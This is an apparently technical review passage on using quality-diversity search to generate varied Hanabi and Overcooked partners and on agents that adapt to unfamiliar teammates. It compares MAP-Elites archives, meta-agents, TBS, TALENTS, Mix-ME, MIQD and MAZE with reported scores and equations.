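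This matters because the group next wanted an agent to recognise what kind of partner it has and adapt. In 2020, Canaan and colleagues therefore replaced risk aversion with information per play, which depends only on what everyone at the table knows. It is the average number of facts (colour and rank) that a player knew about each card they played, divided by two to give a number between 0 and 1. If a player plays four cards and knows both facts about the first, one about each of the next two and none about the last, the average is 1 and the information per play is 0.5.

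The new measure also allows for players who rely on conventions. If two players agree that a hint about yellow means "play your second card", they can do well while playing cards they know nothing about. A player with very low risk aversion can't do well this way, because it plays cards that are probably unplayable.

Both papers divide each measure into 20 equal intervals, which gives an archive of 400 cells.

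### What the searches found

Canaan and colleagues ran the search three times for each paper. They counted a cell as filled only if its elite scored above zero.

| Run | Candidates | Filled cells | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, run 1 | 1,000,000 | 326 | 8.20 | 20.51 |
| 2019, run 2 | 750,000 | 326 | 8.27 | 20.68 |
| 2019, run 3 | 147,000 | 324 | 7.85 | 20.16 |
| 2020, run 1 | 1,000,000 | 311 | 10.02 | 20.43 |
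| 2020, run 2 | 1,000,000 | 311 | 9.99 | 19.99 |
| 2020, run 3 | 1,000,000 | 310 | 10.11 | 20.31 |

The third run of 2019 tested far fewer candidates than the others but filled almost as many cells. The search apparently finds most types of player early and then improves them slowly.

The best player in the first run gave hints on 45–50% of the turns when it could and had a risk aversion of 0.80–0.85. Canaan and colleagues compared it over 20,000 games with the best two-player agent from their 2018 search, which had looked only for high scores. The new player averaged 20.33 and the old one 20.11, so searching for variety had still produced a strong best player. The new player had averaged 20.51 before this retest, but some drop was expected because that score was the highest of several hundred noisy averages.

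Most of the population was much weaker. In that first run, only 73 of the 326 elites averaged 15 points or more, and none of the 172 with a risk aversion below 0.5 averaged as much as 9. Fifty elites averaged less than one point, while a player that moved at random in the 2018 competition scored 1.18 in two-player games with a copy of itself.

A longer search would not fix this, because risk aversion is partly a measure of skill. To fill a cell at the low end, a player has to keep playing cards that are probably wrong. The change of measure is probably one reason the 2020 archives have higher mean scores. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) later required partners to be "reasonable", which rules out sabotage, as well as skilled and varied. Many of the low-risk-aversion players would fail that standard. Canaan and colleagues suggest discarding cells with low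 scores.

The population may also contain fewer distinct players than filled cells. In the first run, the four cells that meet at a communicativeness of 0.75 and a risk aversion of 0.80 all have an average score of exactly 17.68. The most likely explanation is that one strategy lies on the border and noise in measuring these two traits put copies of it in all four cells.

### Empty cells

In the 2019 archive, 74 cells had no player that scored above zero. These cells are all at the low end of communicativeness, mostly where risk aversion is very high or very low. A very cautious player needs hints before it will play a card, so when its partner is a copy that hardly ever gives hints, neither learns enough to play anything. Players with very low risk aversion have a similar problem, because they need hints to identify cards that are definitely unplayable.

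The 2020 archives have a similar gap for players who give few hints but play only cards they know a lot about. Such a player could still be useful to a partner who gives many hints, but the search can't detect this because it tests each player only with a copy of itself. The gap could matter for a population meant to stand in for people. Canaan and colleagues observe that beginners usually play only cards they know everything about, so a beginner who also seldom gives hints would fall in the gap.

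### How the players scored with one another

For the first 2019 archive, Canaan and colleagues paired every player with every other and with itself, and ran 400 games per pair, about 43 million in all. The average score was 6.64, compared with 8.20 in self-play. Scores generally fell as the distance between two players' cells grew, so the two measures capture differences that affect cooperation.

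The weakest players were an exception, as they tended to score higher with a strong partner than with a copy of themselves. The strongest players scored much lower when paired with others. The player that scored 20.51 in self-play averaged 12.47 across the whole population, and no player averaged more than 12.55.

Four players with low communicativeness did surprisingly well with others. They scored only about 1.5 points in self-play but averaged between 6 and 8 across the population. They were also the best available partners for ten players, all with a risk aversion below 0.2. Canaan and colleagues suspect that these reckless players use hints to find unplayable cards and then play them, so a partner who gives few hints helps them avoid this mistake. MAP-Elites selects players for the archive by their self-play scores, which don't reflect how useful these four are as partners.

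### Same cell, different run

A generated pool of players has to be kept secret unless a new run produces players that designers have not already seen. Canaan and colleagues therefore compared players from the same cell in different runs.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with different rules, out of 15 | 14.24 | 14.26 |
| Same action in the same game state | 58% | 62% |
| Mean self-play score | 8.10 | 10.04 |
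| Mean score when paired across runs | 8.07 | 10.02 |

On average, two players' lists shared less than one rule in the same position. Different lists can produce the same moves, so the researchers also recorded roughly 140,000 game states in 2019 and 150,000 in 2020 and checked which move each player would choose in each one. The states had 13 legal moves on average, so two players choosing at random would agree about 8% of the time. Players from the same cell agreed far more often, but still chose different moves in about two states out of five. Even so, they scored almost exactly as well together as with copies of themselves.

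The overall average for the first 2019 archive fell by 0.03 when players were paired across runs. Weak players could hide a larger loss among strong ones, since a pair that scores one point has little to lose. But if the 73 strongest players had each lost five points, the average would have fallen by more than a point, unless other pairs had gained.

The percentage of matching actions is a poor guide to whether two players can cooperate, because it counts every difference equally. Many differences are harmless, such as which of two useless cards a player discards. But a single difference can be disastrous if one player means a hint as "save this card" and the other takes it as "play this card". Only playing the agents together can distinguish the harmless differences from the disastrous ones.

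The rule library probably explains much of this compatibility. All the players give and read hints using rules from the same set of 135, most of which follow a hint's literal meaning or a common-sense reading of it. None of the published rules resemble the arbitrary colour signals that Hu and colleagues found among self-play agents. The players therefore differ in how much they communicate and how much risk they take, but have few clashing conventions.

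This also weakens the case for publishing the generator. A designer could run it in advance, work out which cell a partner they had never seen belongs to, and respond with their own player from that cell. On these figures, the pair would score about as well as the partner would with a copy of itself. The designer would still have to identify the cell during play, which the adaptive agent in the 2020 paper attempts to do.

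### Where human players fall

The two measures leave out much of what a partner would notice. Communicativeness records how often a player gives hints, but not which hints it chooses. A player that points out playable cards may therefore compete for the same cell as one that warns about cards the team needs to keep.

Canaan and colleagues chose both measures because they are easy to calculate and seemed strategically important. They did not check where human players fall in the archive. In 2020 they listed this as an open question, along with whether the measures capture the differences between human players.

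Dizdarević and colleagues have since calculated the same two measures for 101,096 two-player games from an online Hanabi site. Communicativeness averaged 0.47 and information per play averaged 0.44. The best players in the 2020 archives gave hints only slightly more often (0.50 to 0.60), but their information per play was much higher (0.70 to 0.80). On average, people therefore knew less than one of the two facts about a card when they played it, while the best rule-based players usually waited until they knew more.

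The human players were also better at the game, averaging 23.37 points in a published sample of 1,858 games, about three more than the best player in any of the archives. They follow a large set of shared conventions, which let them infer what a card is without needing both a colour hint and a rank hint. The 2020 paper described such strong play with little information as possible in theory, but the hand-written rules appear unable to produce it.

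These are averages over experienced players who share one family of conventions. They don't show how widely individuals spread across the archive, or where beginners would fall.

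## Could an agent use the Hanabi population to adapt to a new partner?

Canaan and colleagues ended their 2019 paper by proposing an agent that would work out a teammate's style during play and respond with a matching style from its own repertoire. In 2020 they built one, which they called a meta-agent. It scored worse than an agent that never adapted, because it usually placed its partner in the wrong cell.

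### A generalist and a table of specialists

The meta-agent needs one policy for partners it cannot yet place and another for each cell of the archive. Canaan and colleagues took all of these from the archive itself. They paired every player in a population with every other for several hundred games and recorded each pair's average, $\mathrm{score}(a,b)$. The generalist $G$ is the player with the best average over the whole population $A$:

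$$G=\arg\max_{a\in A}\ \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b\in A}\mathrm{score}(a,b)$$

The specialist for cell $c$ is the player that scores highest with that cell's elite, $e_c$:

$$R(c)=\arg\max_{a\in A}\ \mathrm{score}(a,e_c)$$

The specialists for all filled cells form a response table. Each specialist is only the best partner already in the archive, because nobody used reinforcement learning to train a new policy against the population.

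During play, the meta-agent keeps a running estimate of its partner's communicativeness and information per play, which together determine the partner's cell. It follows the generalist until it has played more than a set number of turns with a partner, then follows the specialist for the estimated cell. (The paper's pseudocode reverses these two cases, but its text is clear.) The estimate carries over from one game to the next.

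The generalists from the three populations were more cautious than the archive's highest scorers. Their information per play was between 0.80 and 0.95, compared with 0.70 to 0.80, and they gave hints slightly less often. Many of the specialists hint at almost every opportunity. These specialists suit partners with an information per play of 0.5 or less, which will play a card they know nothing about but use information when they have it. Some of the most reckless players in the 2019 archive had instead needed a partner that seldom hinted.

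### Scores with and without the right cell

Canaan and colleagues compared three versions of the meta-agent. The "oracle" version was given the partner's true cell, the generalist version never adapted, and the adaptive version estimated the cell and used the response table from the start. Waiting longer before switching to the table made little difference to how well the adaptive version then played. The researchers built each version from each of the three populations and had it play 1,000 games with every member of all three.

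| Version | Own population | Other two populations | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 12.99 | 12.59 | 12.72 |
| Generalist | 12.25 | 11.93 | 12.04 |
| Adaptive | 10.37 | 10.34 | 10.35 |

The oracle scored about 0.7 points higher than the generalist, which is the most this design could gain from adapting, even if the agent were always given the right cell. A policy trained specifically for each cell might gain more. When the agent had to estimate the cell, it scored 1.7 points lower than it did without adapting.

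A specialist chosen for one player mostly also suits a player from the same cell in a different run. The oracle scored only 0.4 points lower with the other two populations and stayed well ahead of the generalist. The response table was therefore usable, and the problem was the estimates.

### How the meta-agent changes its partner's behaviour

Canaan and colleagues checked one adaptive agent's final estimates for all 311 partners in its own population. The estimates were off by an average of 0.11 for communicativeness and 0.27 for information per play. Cells are 0.05 wide, so the average error was about two cells for communicativeness and more than five for information per play.

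The errors are too large to be explained by a lack of data, because the meta-agent had played 1,000 games with each partner. Chance errors would also have roughly cancelled out, but most of the estimates were too low, by 0.07 and 0.20 on average. Canaan and colleagues suspect that a partner behaves differently depending on whom it plays with. The archive records how each player behaves with a copy of itself, but the meta-agent observes how that player behaves with the meta-agent.

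Suppose Alice plays any card that is at least 60% likely to be playable. At the start of a game every 1 is playable, so if her partner points out a 1, she plays it knowing only its rank. If her partner points out a red card instead, it is probably unplayable, since only three of the ten red cards are 1s. She waits for a second hint and plays the card knowing both its color and its rank.

Suppose copies of Alice usually hint at colours first. When she plays ten cards in self-play, she knows both the colour and rank of eight of them and only one of the two for the rest, so her information per play is 0.90. With the meta-agent, which prefers to hint at ranks, she knows both for four cards and only one for six, which gives 0.70. Alice's rule has not changed, but she now appears to be four cells away from her place in the archive. If the meta-agent then switches to a specialist that gives different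 hints, her behaviour will shift again.

The smaller error for communicativeness suggests that some measures depend less on the partner than others. Canaan and colleagues propose looking for more stable measures, or trying several strategies with a partner and recording its response to each. It might also help to record how every archive member behaves with the generalist, and to follow the generalist while estimating the new partner's behavior, so that both sets of measures describe play with the generalist.

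### Comparing moves instead of averages

A later version does without the estimated cell. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad Hoc Partners in Hanabi*, describe a "Bayesian Meta-Agent" that starts with a set of MAP-Elites players as hypotheses about its partner. It considers them equally likely at first and updates their probabilities as it plays. In general, a Bayesian update favours the policies that were most likely to produce the moves observed:

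$$P(k\mid a_1,\dots,a_T)\ \propto\ P(k)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_k(a_t\mid o_t)$$

Here $\pi_k(a_t\mid o_t)$ is the probability that player $k$ would make move $a_t$ after observing $o_t$. In Hanabi the calculation also has to allow for cards that the partner can see and the agent can't.

Comparing moves should avoid much of the interference, because a policy specifies a move for every situation, including ones the player never reaches with a copy of itself. Under her rule, Alice plays a card she knows is a 1 and keeps a red card of unknown rank. Her moves are evidence for the same rule whichever hints she receives.

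The adaptive version of this agent beat the generalist over ten games with the same partner when the training and evaluation populations were the same. In that case, the partner's exact policy was among the agent's hypotheses. A new partner's policy would not be, and even players from the same cell in different runs often choose different moves.

Others have used similar methods in Hanabi. The winner of the 2018 competition tracked which player model in its pool best matched its current partner. *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination* (2022) uses a belief about the partner to choose among previously trained agents and reports strong scores with unseen partners.

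### Learned agents with hand-written partners

Specialists will not necessarily beat a generalist. In another experiment, *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020), Canaan, Togelius and colleagues trained neural networks with Rainbow, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested them with seven hand-written players from earlier research on the competition. They did not use the MAP-Elites archive, because that would have meant rewriting many more rules for the software that Rainbow ran on.

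Five agents trained by self-play averaged between 18.6 and 19.1 points with one another, but only 3.69 to 4.67 with the hand-written players. A team that lost all its lives scored zero, so these figures are not comparable with the meta-agent's. An agent that practised with all seven hand-written players averaged 10.38 with them, but 5.62 with a copy of itself, which it had not practised with.

Canaan and colleagues also trained seven specialists, each with a single hand-written partner. The specialists averaged 8.76 with their own partners, less than the agent trained with all seven. That agent had spent only a seventh of its training with each partner and had almost no memory it could use to tell them apart. With one very cautious player it scored 16.31, while the specialist for that player scored 11.01. They suggest that meeting varied behaviour may have taught the agent more than specialising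 in one partner would have, at least with this amount of training.

They proposed repeating the experiment with an agent that had a longer memory and training partners from a quality-diversity algorithm. Five years later, *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) still described unfamiliar partners as a weakness of learned agents.

### One best response for each cluster

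In Overcooked, trained specialists have done better. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue that a cooperator trained with a large population tends to settle for one safe strategy, because that is easier than learning to recognise partners and respond to each. They illustrate this with a game in which each partner has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4. A single cooperator matched their method when there were few training partners, but fell behind as more were added.

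The method, TBS, begins with ten pairs of agents, trained with random bonuses for events such as picking up a plate so that they develop different habits. It groups the pairs by how well they play together instead of by measures chosen in advance. The similarity of pairs $A$ and $B$ is

$$s(A,B)=\frac{J_{AB}+J_{BA}}{J_{AA}+J_{BB}}$$

Here $J_{AB}$ is the average score when the first player of $A$ plays with the second player of $B$. If each pair scores 200 by itself and the swapped pairs score 150, the similarity is 0.75. A clustering algorithm then chooses the clusters and their number. Ni and colleagues train a new best response for each cluster, whereas the Hanabi meta-agent had to select one from the archive.

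To infer a new partner's cluster, TBS uses neural networks that predict which object the partner will handle next and where, such as an onion it will put in a particular pot. One network learns from each cluster, and a general network learns from all of them. At every step, TBS compares the predictions:

$$D_i=\sum_t\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(c_t^i[j]\ \middle\|\ c_t^{\text{all}}[j]\right)$$

Here $c_t^i[j]$ is the probability that cluster $i$'s network assigns to action $j$ at time $t$, and $c_t^{\text{all}}[j]$ is the probability that the general network assigns to it. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probabilities are and is zero if they are equal. TBS starts the game with a randomly chosen best response, then follows the best response for the cluster with the smallest total.

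Ni and colleagues tested TBS in seven kitchens with ten held-out partners. TBS matched or beat a single best response to the whole population in six kitchens when the cooks could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it. In Counter Circuit, both methods improved as the population grew from 5 to 75, but TBS improved more. The held-out partners came from the same random-bonus method as the training partners, so this was a fairly easy test of cooperation with new partners.

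TBS deals with part of the interference problem. Each cluster's network learns from games between that cluster's partners and the best response to them, so its training data include how those partners behave with the cooperator's own policies. Only the general network also learns from mismatched games, in which the cooperator follows the best response for a different cluster. The cluster networks' predictions may therefore be less reliable early in a game, when TBS has probably chosen the wrong response. Ni and colleagues did not measure how much a partner's behaviour changes with the response TBS uses.

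### Learned latent strategies

Li, Shi and colleagues introduced TALENTS in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025). The method trains one cooperator and gives it an estimate of its partner's type. The details and results below come from a fuller paper, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025).

A neural network called a variational autoencoder learns from recorded games to compress 50 steps of an agent's play into eight numbers. It uses those numbers and the agent's current view to predict the agent's next action. The researchers divide these eight-number descriptions into clusters and use the same network to generate training partners from each cluster. The cooperator learns which actions to favour with partners from each cluster.

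In a new game, every cluster $c$ has a weight $w_c$, which starts at $1/K$ for $K$ clusters. After each partner action $a$, TALENTS updates the weights in two steps:

$$\tilde w_c=\frac{w_c\,p_c(a)^{\eta}}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(a)^{\eta}},\qquad w_c\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $p_c(a)$ is the probability of the action under cluster $c$, and $\eta$ sets how strongly each action affects the weights. With $\eta=1$ and $\alpha=0$, this is the Bayesian update again. The $\alpha$ term shares some weight among all the clusters, so that the agent can adapt if the partner changes strategy. With eleven clusters and the researchers' value of $\alpha=0.4$, no weight falls below about 0.036. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through a game, a version without sharing failed to adjust.

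The researchers considered compressing the new partner's recent play and using the result directly, but rejected this because play at test time can differ from the training records, especially with people. A similar problem caused the Hanabi meta-agent to fail. Predicting each action from the current situation reduces the problem, but the predictions still come from games without the cooperator. The method's mathematical guarantee does not solve this either, because it limits the errors in predicting the partner's actions, while the team's score also depends on how the partner reacts to the cooperator.

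The next table gives average scores with 12 held-out partners in a more complicated version of Overcooked. All three cooperators used the same population of 24 agents with different preferences. GAMMA also trains with generated partners, but according to *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), it does not cluster them or infer the partner's type during play.

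| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Single best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

TALENTS won clearly in two kitchens, roughly tied with the single best response in Ring and lost in Forced Coordination. The researchers think weak or unhelpful generated partners caused the loss. In that kitchen neither cook can serve a dish alone, so a cooperator paired with such a partner earns little reward to learn from.

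Dividing partners into types seems to help, though the number of types matters. In the open kitchen, TALENTS scored 651 with one type, 866 with eleven and 649 with sixteen. A population may not be essential for good results. E3T instead trains through self-play with a partner that sometimes acts at random, and learns to predict that partner's actions. In a preliminary comparison across kitchens, E3T averaged 549, compared with 606 for TALENTS, 374 for GAMMA and 344 for the single best response.

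TALENTS also worked with people, although it had learned only from artificial agents. In an online study, 119 people each played one four-minute game with TALENTS, one with GAMMA and one with the single best response. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than the other teams, and people rated it as more fluent and trustworthy than the single best response. The study did not include E3T.

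## How can quality-diversity search produce teams of neural networks?

The Hanabi search could store one list of 15 rules per cell because each player played with a copy of itself. Neural networks are much larger than these lists, and each member of a team may need a different one. *Mix-ME* (Ingvarsson, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2023) splits one simulated running robot among six agents, one per joint. Each agent's network has only two layers of 64 units, but the team has about 29,000 adjustable weights.

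A QD algorithm can treat a whole team as one solution by joining its members' weights into a single list, as Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues do in their Overcooked search. The researcher then has to decide whose behaviour the measures should describe and how to tell which member earned the team's score.

### Team-level and member-level measures

A team-level measure describes what the members do together, such as how many onions a pair of cooks puts in the pots. A member-level measure describes one agent, such as how many onions the first cook puts in. Suppose each cook in one pair puts in 10 onions, while in another pair the first cook puts in all 20 and the second delivers the soup. A team-level count puts both pairs in the same cell, but the two first cooks would be very different partners for a cooperator that replaced the second cook.

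Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2017), in *Novelty-Driven Cooperative Coevolution*, found that member-level measures also have a drawback. They evolved three simulated predators, each in a separate population, to catch a prey at least as fast as the predators, and rewarded both team success and new behaviour. One version judged novelty for the whole team by whether it caught the prey, how long the chase lasted, how close the predators ended up to the prey and how far apart they stayed. The other version judged each predator separately on similar features.

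Rewarding new team behaviour produced successful teams at every level of difficulty. Rewarding new individual behaviour produced varied predators, but their teams were less varied and often failed even at the easiest level. Gomes and colleagues suggest that the predators kept changing before their teammates could adapt to them. However, the aim was to find a good team, and a researcher who wants varied training partners has more reason to measure individual members, since a cooperator will play with them one at a time.

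### Which member earned the score?

If a skilled cook and a cook who blocks the way earn 60 points together, the archive records 60 for the pair. When a better pair takes their cell, the search discards the skilled cook along with the weak one. Working out how much each member contributed is called the credit assignment problem.

One remedy is to test each member with several random teammates and use its best result. When Gomes and colleagues tried this, it helped teams of two predators but made no difference or lowered the scores for teams of three. The number of possible teams grows rapidly with the number of members, so results with a few random teammates may be a poor measure of how good a member is.

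Another remedy is to reward each agent for its own behaviour. Rollins and Schrum (2017), in *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity*, found that this worked better than rewarding the team, even though the task was cooperative. Dixit and Tumer, in *Behavior Exploration and Team Balancing for Heterogeneous Multiagent Coordination*, also use agent-specific rewards when searching for varied behaviour. But Ingvarsson and colleagues point out that such rewards are not always available. They can also be hard to design. For example, a cook rewarded for picking up plates might collect plates that nobody needs. Dixit, Gonzalez and Tumer (2022), in *Diversifying behaviors for learning*, instead use the team's score to direct each agent's search.

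### Mix-ME: new teams from old members

Mix-ME does not try to divide the credit. It extends MAP-Elites to teams and gives each member a chance to play with new teammates:

1. Start the archive with random teams, each stored as a whole.
2. Make about two-thirds of the new teams by mutation, using two methods that change the weights of archived teams.
3. Make the rest by team crossover. For a team of three, draw three archived teams at random, then take the first member of the first team, the second member of the second team and the third member of the third.
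4. Test each new team and keep or discard it by the usual MAP-Elites rule.

Ingvarsson and colleagues compare crossover to a coach picking a goalkeeper from one team and a striker from another. Crossover works only if the agents can cooperate with new teammates, so it should be least useful in games such as the lever game, where teams develop incompatible conventions.

The tests used five simulated robots, with control of each split among two to six agents. In the four-legged "ant", for example, each agent controlled one leg and sensed mainly the joints near it. All the agents shared a reward, mostly for moving forward. The measures described the team's gait by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. Each run tested about four million teams, and the researchers repeated every experiment ten times.

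Ingvarsson and colleagues compared Mix-ME with a simpler version of MAP-Elites that only mutated whole teams. On the three robots with more than two agents, Mix-ME had higher coverage, a higher QD-score and a stronger best team. On the two-agent walker, it did worse on all three measures, although the difference in QD-score was small. They conclude that mixing members helps less in small teams. This matters for training partners because the standard Overcooked kitchens have only two cooks.

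Mix-ME also needs a lot of computation. The original experiments ran for about 1.2 billion simulated steps. In *Multiagent Quality-Diversity for Effective Adaptation*, Iyer, Aydeniz and colleagues (2025) reimplemented it and ran it for at most 10 million. On a two-agent cheetah and a two-agent walker, it filled more cells than the two other methods they tested, but had the lowest QD-score because its teams were weak. Iyer and colleagues attribute this to the random choice of teammates, though the much shorter runs probably contributed.

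Ingvarsson and colleagues designed Mix-ME to find varied teams that could cope with damage or a changed environment. To test this, they weakened a leg or changed gravity and looked for the archived team that coped best. They didn't test any team member with an unfamiliar partner.

### MIQD: gradients towards a chosen behaviour

*Quality-Diversity for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces much of the random search with gradients. Its method, MIQD, also stores whole teams by gait. In each round, MIQD takes eight teams from the archive, chooses a target behaviour at random, and trains the teams to score higher and to get closer to that behaviour.

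Like PGA-ME, MIQD gets its gradients from a critic. During training the critic has access to the full state of the robot and every agent's action, while each agent still acts on its own limited observations. The critic learns to satisfy

$$Q(s,u,d^*)=r(s,u)+I(s,u;d^*)+\gamma\max_{u'}Q(s',u',d^*)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $u$ is the team's combined action, $d^*$ is the target behaviour, and $s'$ and $u'$ are the next state and action. The ordinary reward is $r$, and $I$ is a bonus for actions that go with the target behaviour.

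The bonus is based on mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If a kitchen had a target of mostly tomato soup, picking up a tomato would earn a bonus because it is common in that style of cooking and rare in others. Picking up a plate would earn little, because cooks of every style do it. To estimate the mutual information, MIQD trains another network, $T$, to distinguish actions and behaviours that occurred together from ones paired at random:

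$$I(X;Y)=\sup_T\ \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}[T(x,y)]-\log\mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(y)}\!\left[e^{T(x,y)}\right]$$

The first average covers the real pairs and the second covers the random ones.

MIQD measures behaviour over fragments of 50 time steps, because a robot's gait can change during a run and an average over the whole run may describe no part of it well. The critic learns from single steps, so Chen and colleagues derive a bonus for each step from the mutual information over a fragment. Their derivation drops a logarithm, which makes the result an approximation.

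The critic also helps with credit assignment. To update one agent, MIQD holds the teammates' actions fixed and calculates how changing that agent's action would affect the predicted reward. Two members of the same team can therefore receive different corrections, even though they share one score. MIQD also samples new teams from around the best recent ones, using a method similar to CMA-ES.

Chen and colleagues tested MIQD on four robots, a cheetah, a walker, a humanoid and an ant, each controlled by two agents. They compared it with four single-agent QD methods adapted for teams, including MAP-Elites and PGA-ME. MIQD performed strongly on all four and clearly led in coverage, QD-score and best score on the cheetah. Replacing the fragments with whole runs lowered the QD-score on the cheetah and walker, and removing the mutual-information bonus lowered coverage. The comparison did not include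 Mix-ME.

Iyer and colleagues report results for a related method, MASQD, which also uses a critic that takes a target behaviour into account. On the two-agent walker, MASQD achieved a best score of 3,830 and coverage of 71%. Removing reinforcement learning cut the best score to 1,130 but barely changed coverage, which was 69%. With an ordinary critic that ignored the target, the best score was 3,080 but coverage was only 40%. Reinforcement learning therefore made the teams much stronger, and giving the critic a target behaviour kept them varied.

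Like Mix-ME, both methods look for teams that work well as they are. Neither study tested whether a member could cooperate with a stranger.

### MAZE: two populations that evolve together

*Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents MAZE, a method for training agents to cooperate with agents they haven't trained with, in tasks where the two players have different roles. In Forced Coordination, one cook can only pass onions and dishes across the counter, while the other has to cook and deliver the soup. Under self-play, one network has to learn both jobs. MAZE instead trains two populations of five networks each, one of cooperators for the first role and one of partners for the second.

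Every generation has three stages:

1. **Pairing.** Each cooperator gets a randomly chosen partner.
2. **Updating.** The pairs play, and both members learn with PPO. Each earns the shared reward plus a bonus that is larger when the networks in its own population act differently.
3. **Selection.** The updated cooperators continue to the next generation. The updated partners compete for places in an archive of up to 20 past and present partners, which supplies the next five.

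For a population of $n$ policies, the bonus at state $s$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi_i(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\bar\pi(a\mid s)}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the population's average policy. If all five cooks would act in the same way, the result is 0. If each would certainly choose a different action, it is $\log 5$, or about 1.61.

MAZE describes each partner by its scores with the five current cooperators, such as (120, 40, 90, 100, 60), and stores partners in an archive without a grid. If a new partner's scores are far enough from those of its closest match in the archive, MAZE adds the new partner. Otherwise, it keeps one of the two at random. When the archive is full, MAZE removes the oldest partner. It then groups partners with similar scores into five clusters and picks a good partner from each. Past partners give the cooperators practice with different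 levels of skill, but unlike MAP-Elites, MAZE doesn't guarantee that the archive keeps the best partner of each type.

After training, the five cooperators vote on every move. Xue and colleagues compared this group with several other methods in four kitchens with unequal roles. Two of these methods, FCP and MEP, train one cooperator with a varied population produced by self-play. The table shows average scores with two kinds of unseen partner: agents trained by self-play and a model trained on records of human play.

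| Kitchen | Self-play partner: FCP | MEP | MAZE | Human model: FCP | MEP | MAZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room, unequal skills | 122 | 86 | 98 | 101 | 90 | 119 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 171 | 190 | 143 | 38 | 92 | 112 |
| Asymmetric Advantages, more unequal | 121 | 108 | 131 | 56 | 79 | 112 |
| Forced Coordination | 80 | 82 | 147 | 27 | 29 | 25 |

MAZE had the highest average when paired with the human model in three kitchens, but its lead over both rivals was statistically significant only in the more unequal version of Asymmetric Advantages. With self-play partners, it won clearly in Forced Coordination and lost in the standard Asymmetric Advantages. Its largest leads came with partners from a separate MAZE run, which is an easier test because the same method trained both sides.

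Some of MAZE's advantage comes from the vote. With the human model, its individual cooperators averaged 101, 96, 99 and 21 in the four kitchens, in the order of the table. The average in the first kitchen only equals the score of FCP's single cooperator.

Xue and colleagues also tested the parts of MAZE separately. With fixed pairs and no diversity bonus or archive, the cooperators scored 44 with the human model in Asymmetric Advantages. Changing partners at random raised this to 101. The archive contributed less. Adding it to the other parts raised the score from 102 to 119 in the unequal Cramped Room and from 105 to 112 in the more unequal Asymmetric Advantages. Scores varied by more than 10 points between runs, and there were only five runs, so the smaller of these two gains could be chance.

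Separate networks for the two roles helped only when the roles differed. In the ordinary Cramped Room, the simplest version of MAZE learned about as well as self-play. In a small trial with eight people in Asymmetric Advantages, MAZE scored higher than FCP and MEP. *Open and real-world human-AI coordination by heterogeneous training with communication* (Guan, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, combines separate training for each role with communication.

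### From archived teams to training partners

| | Mix-ME | MIQD | MAZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the archive stores | Whole teams | Whole teams | Partners for one role |
| What makes entries different | Gait | Gait | Scores with the current cooperators |
| How new candidates arise | Mutation and exchange of members | Mainly gradients towards a target behaviour | Reinforcement learning with changing partners |
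| Tested with unseen partners | No | No | Yes, using the evolved cooperators |
| Finished archive used to train a separate cooperator | No | No | No |

MAZE's results don't show how useful its archive would be to a new cooperator, because MAZE trained its cooperators and partners together. An archive from Mix-ME or MIQD could supply partners if a researcher took one member from each team. But as with the Hanabi players, an agent's score with one teammate may poorly predict how well it plays with others. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues tested a QD population by using it to train a separate cooperator in Overcooked.

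## When do two training partners count as different?

A quality-diversity search treats two partners as different if their measures fall in different cells of the archive. Other methods compare the partners' actions, or check whether the cooperator would have to play differently with each. The choice matters because the population is limited in size, and a near-duplicate takes the place of a partner from which the cooperator could learn something new.

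### Three ways to count the same partners

Suppose three partners work in a kitchen with a counter in the middle. Partner 1 and Partner 2 both fetch onions and leave the serving to their teammate, but Partner 1 walks clockwise round the counter and Partner 2 walks anticlockwise. Partner 3 walks clockwise like Partner 1, but serves the soup and never fetches onions. The cross-play matrix below shows how many soups each partner delivers with its own best response and with the best responses to the other two.

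| | Best response to 1 | Best response to 2 | Best response to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Partner 2 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Partner 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The best responses to Partners 1 and 2 both serve soup. If they are swapped, the team serves one fewer soup because the cooks sometimes bump into each other. With Partner 3, either response is nearly useless, because both cooks wait to serve and rarely cook.

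| What counts as a difference | Distinct partners | Partners grouped together |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 3 | None |
| Measure: onions put in the pot | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Measure: share of steps taken clockwise | 2 | 1 and 3 |
| Both measures | 3 | None |
| Best response, ignoring a loss of one soup | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Best response, counting every loss | 3 | None |

The clockwise measure gives a plausible number but groups the partners wrongly. Partners 1 and 3 would compete for the same cell, so the archive could end up with two onion cooks and nobody who serves. Comparing actions has the opposite weakness, since it counts differences that hardly affect a teammate. For example, the Hanabi players from matching cells in different runs often chose different moves but scored almost as well together as they did with copies of themselves.

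### Partners that act differently

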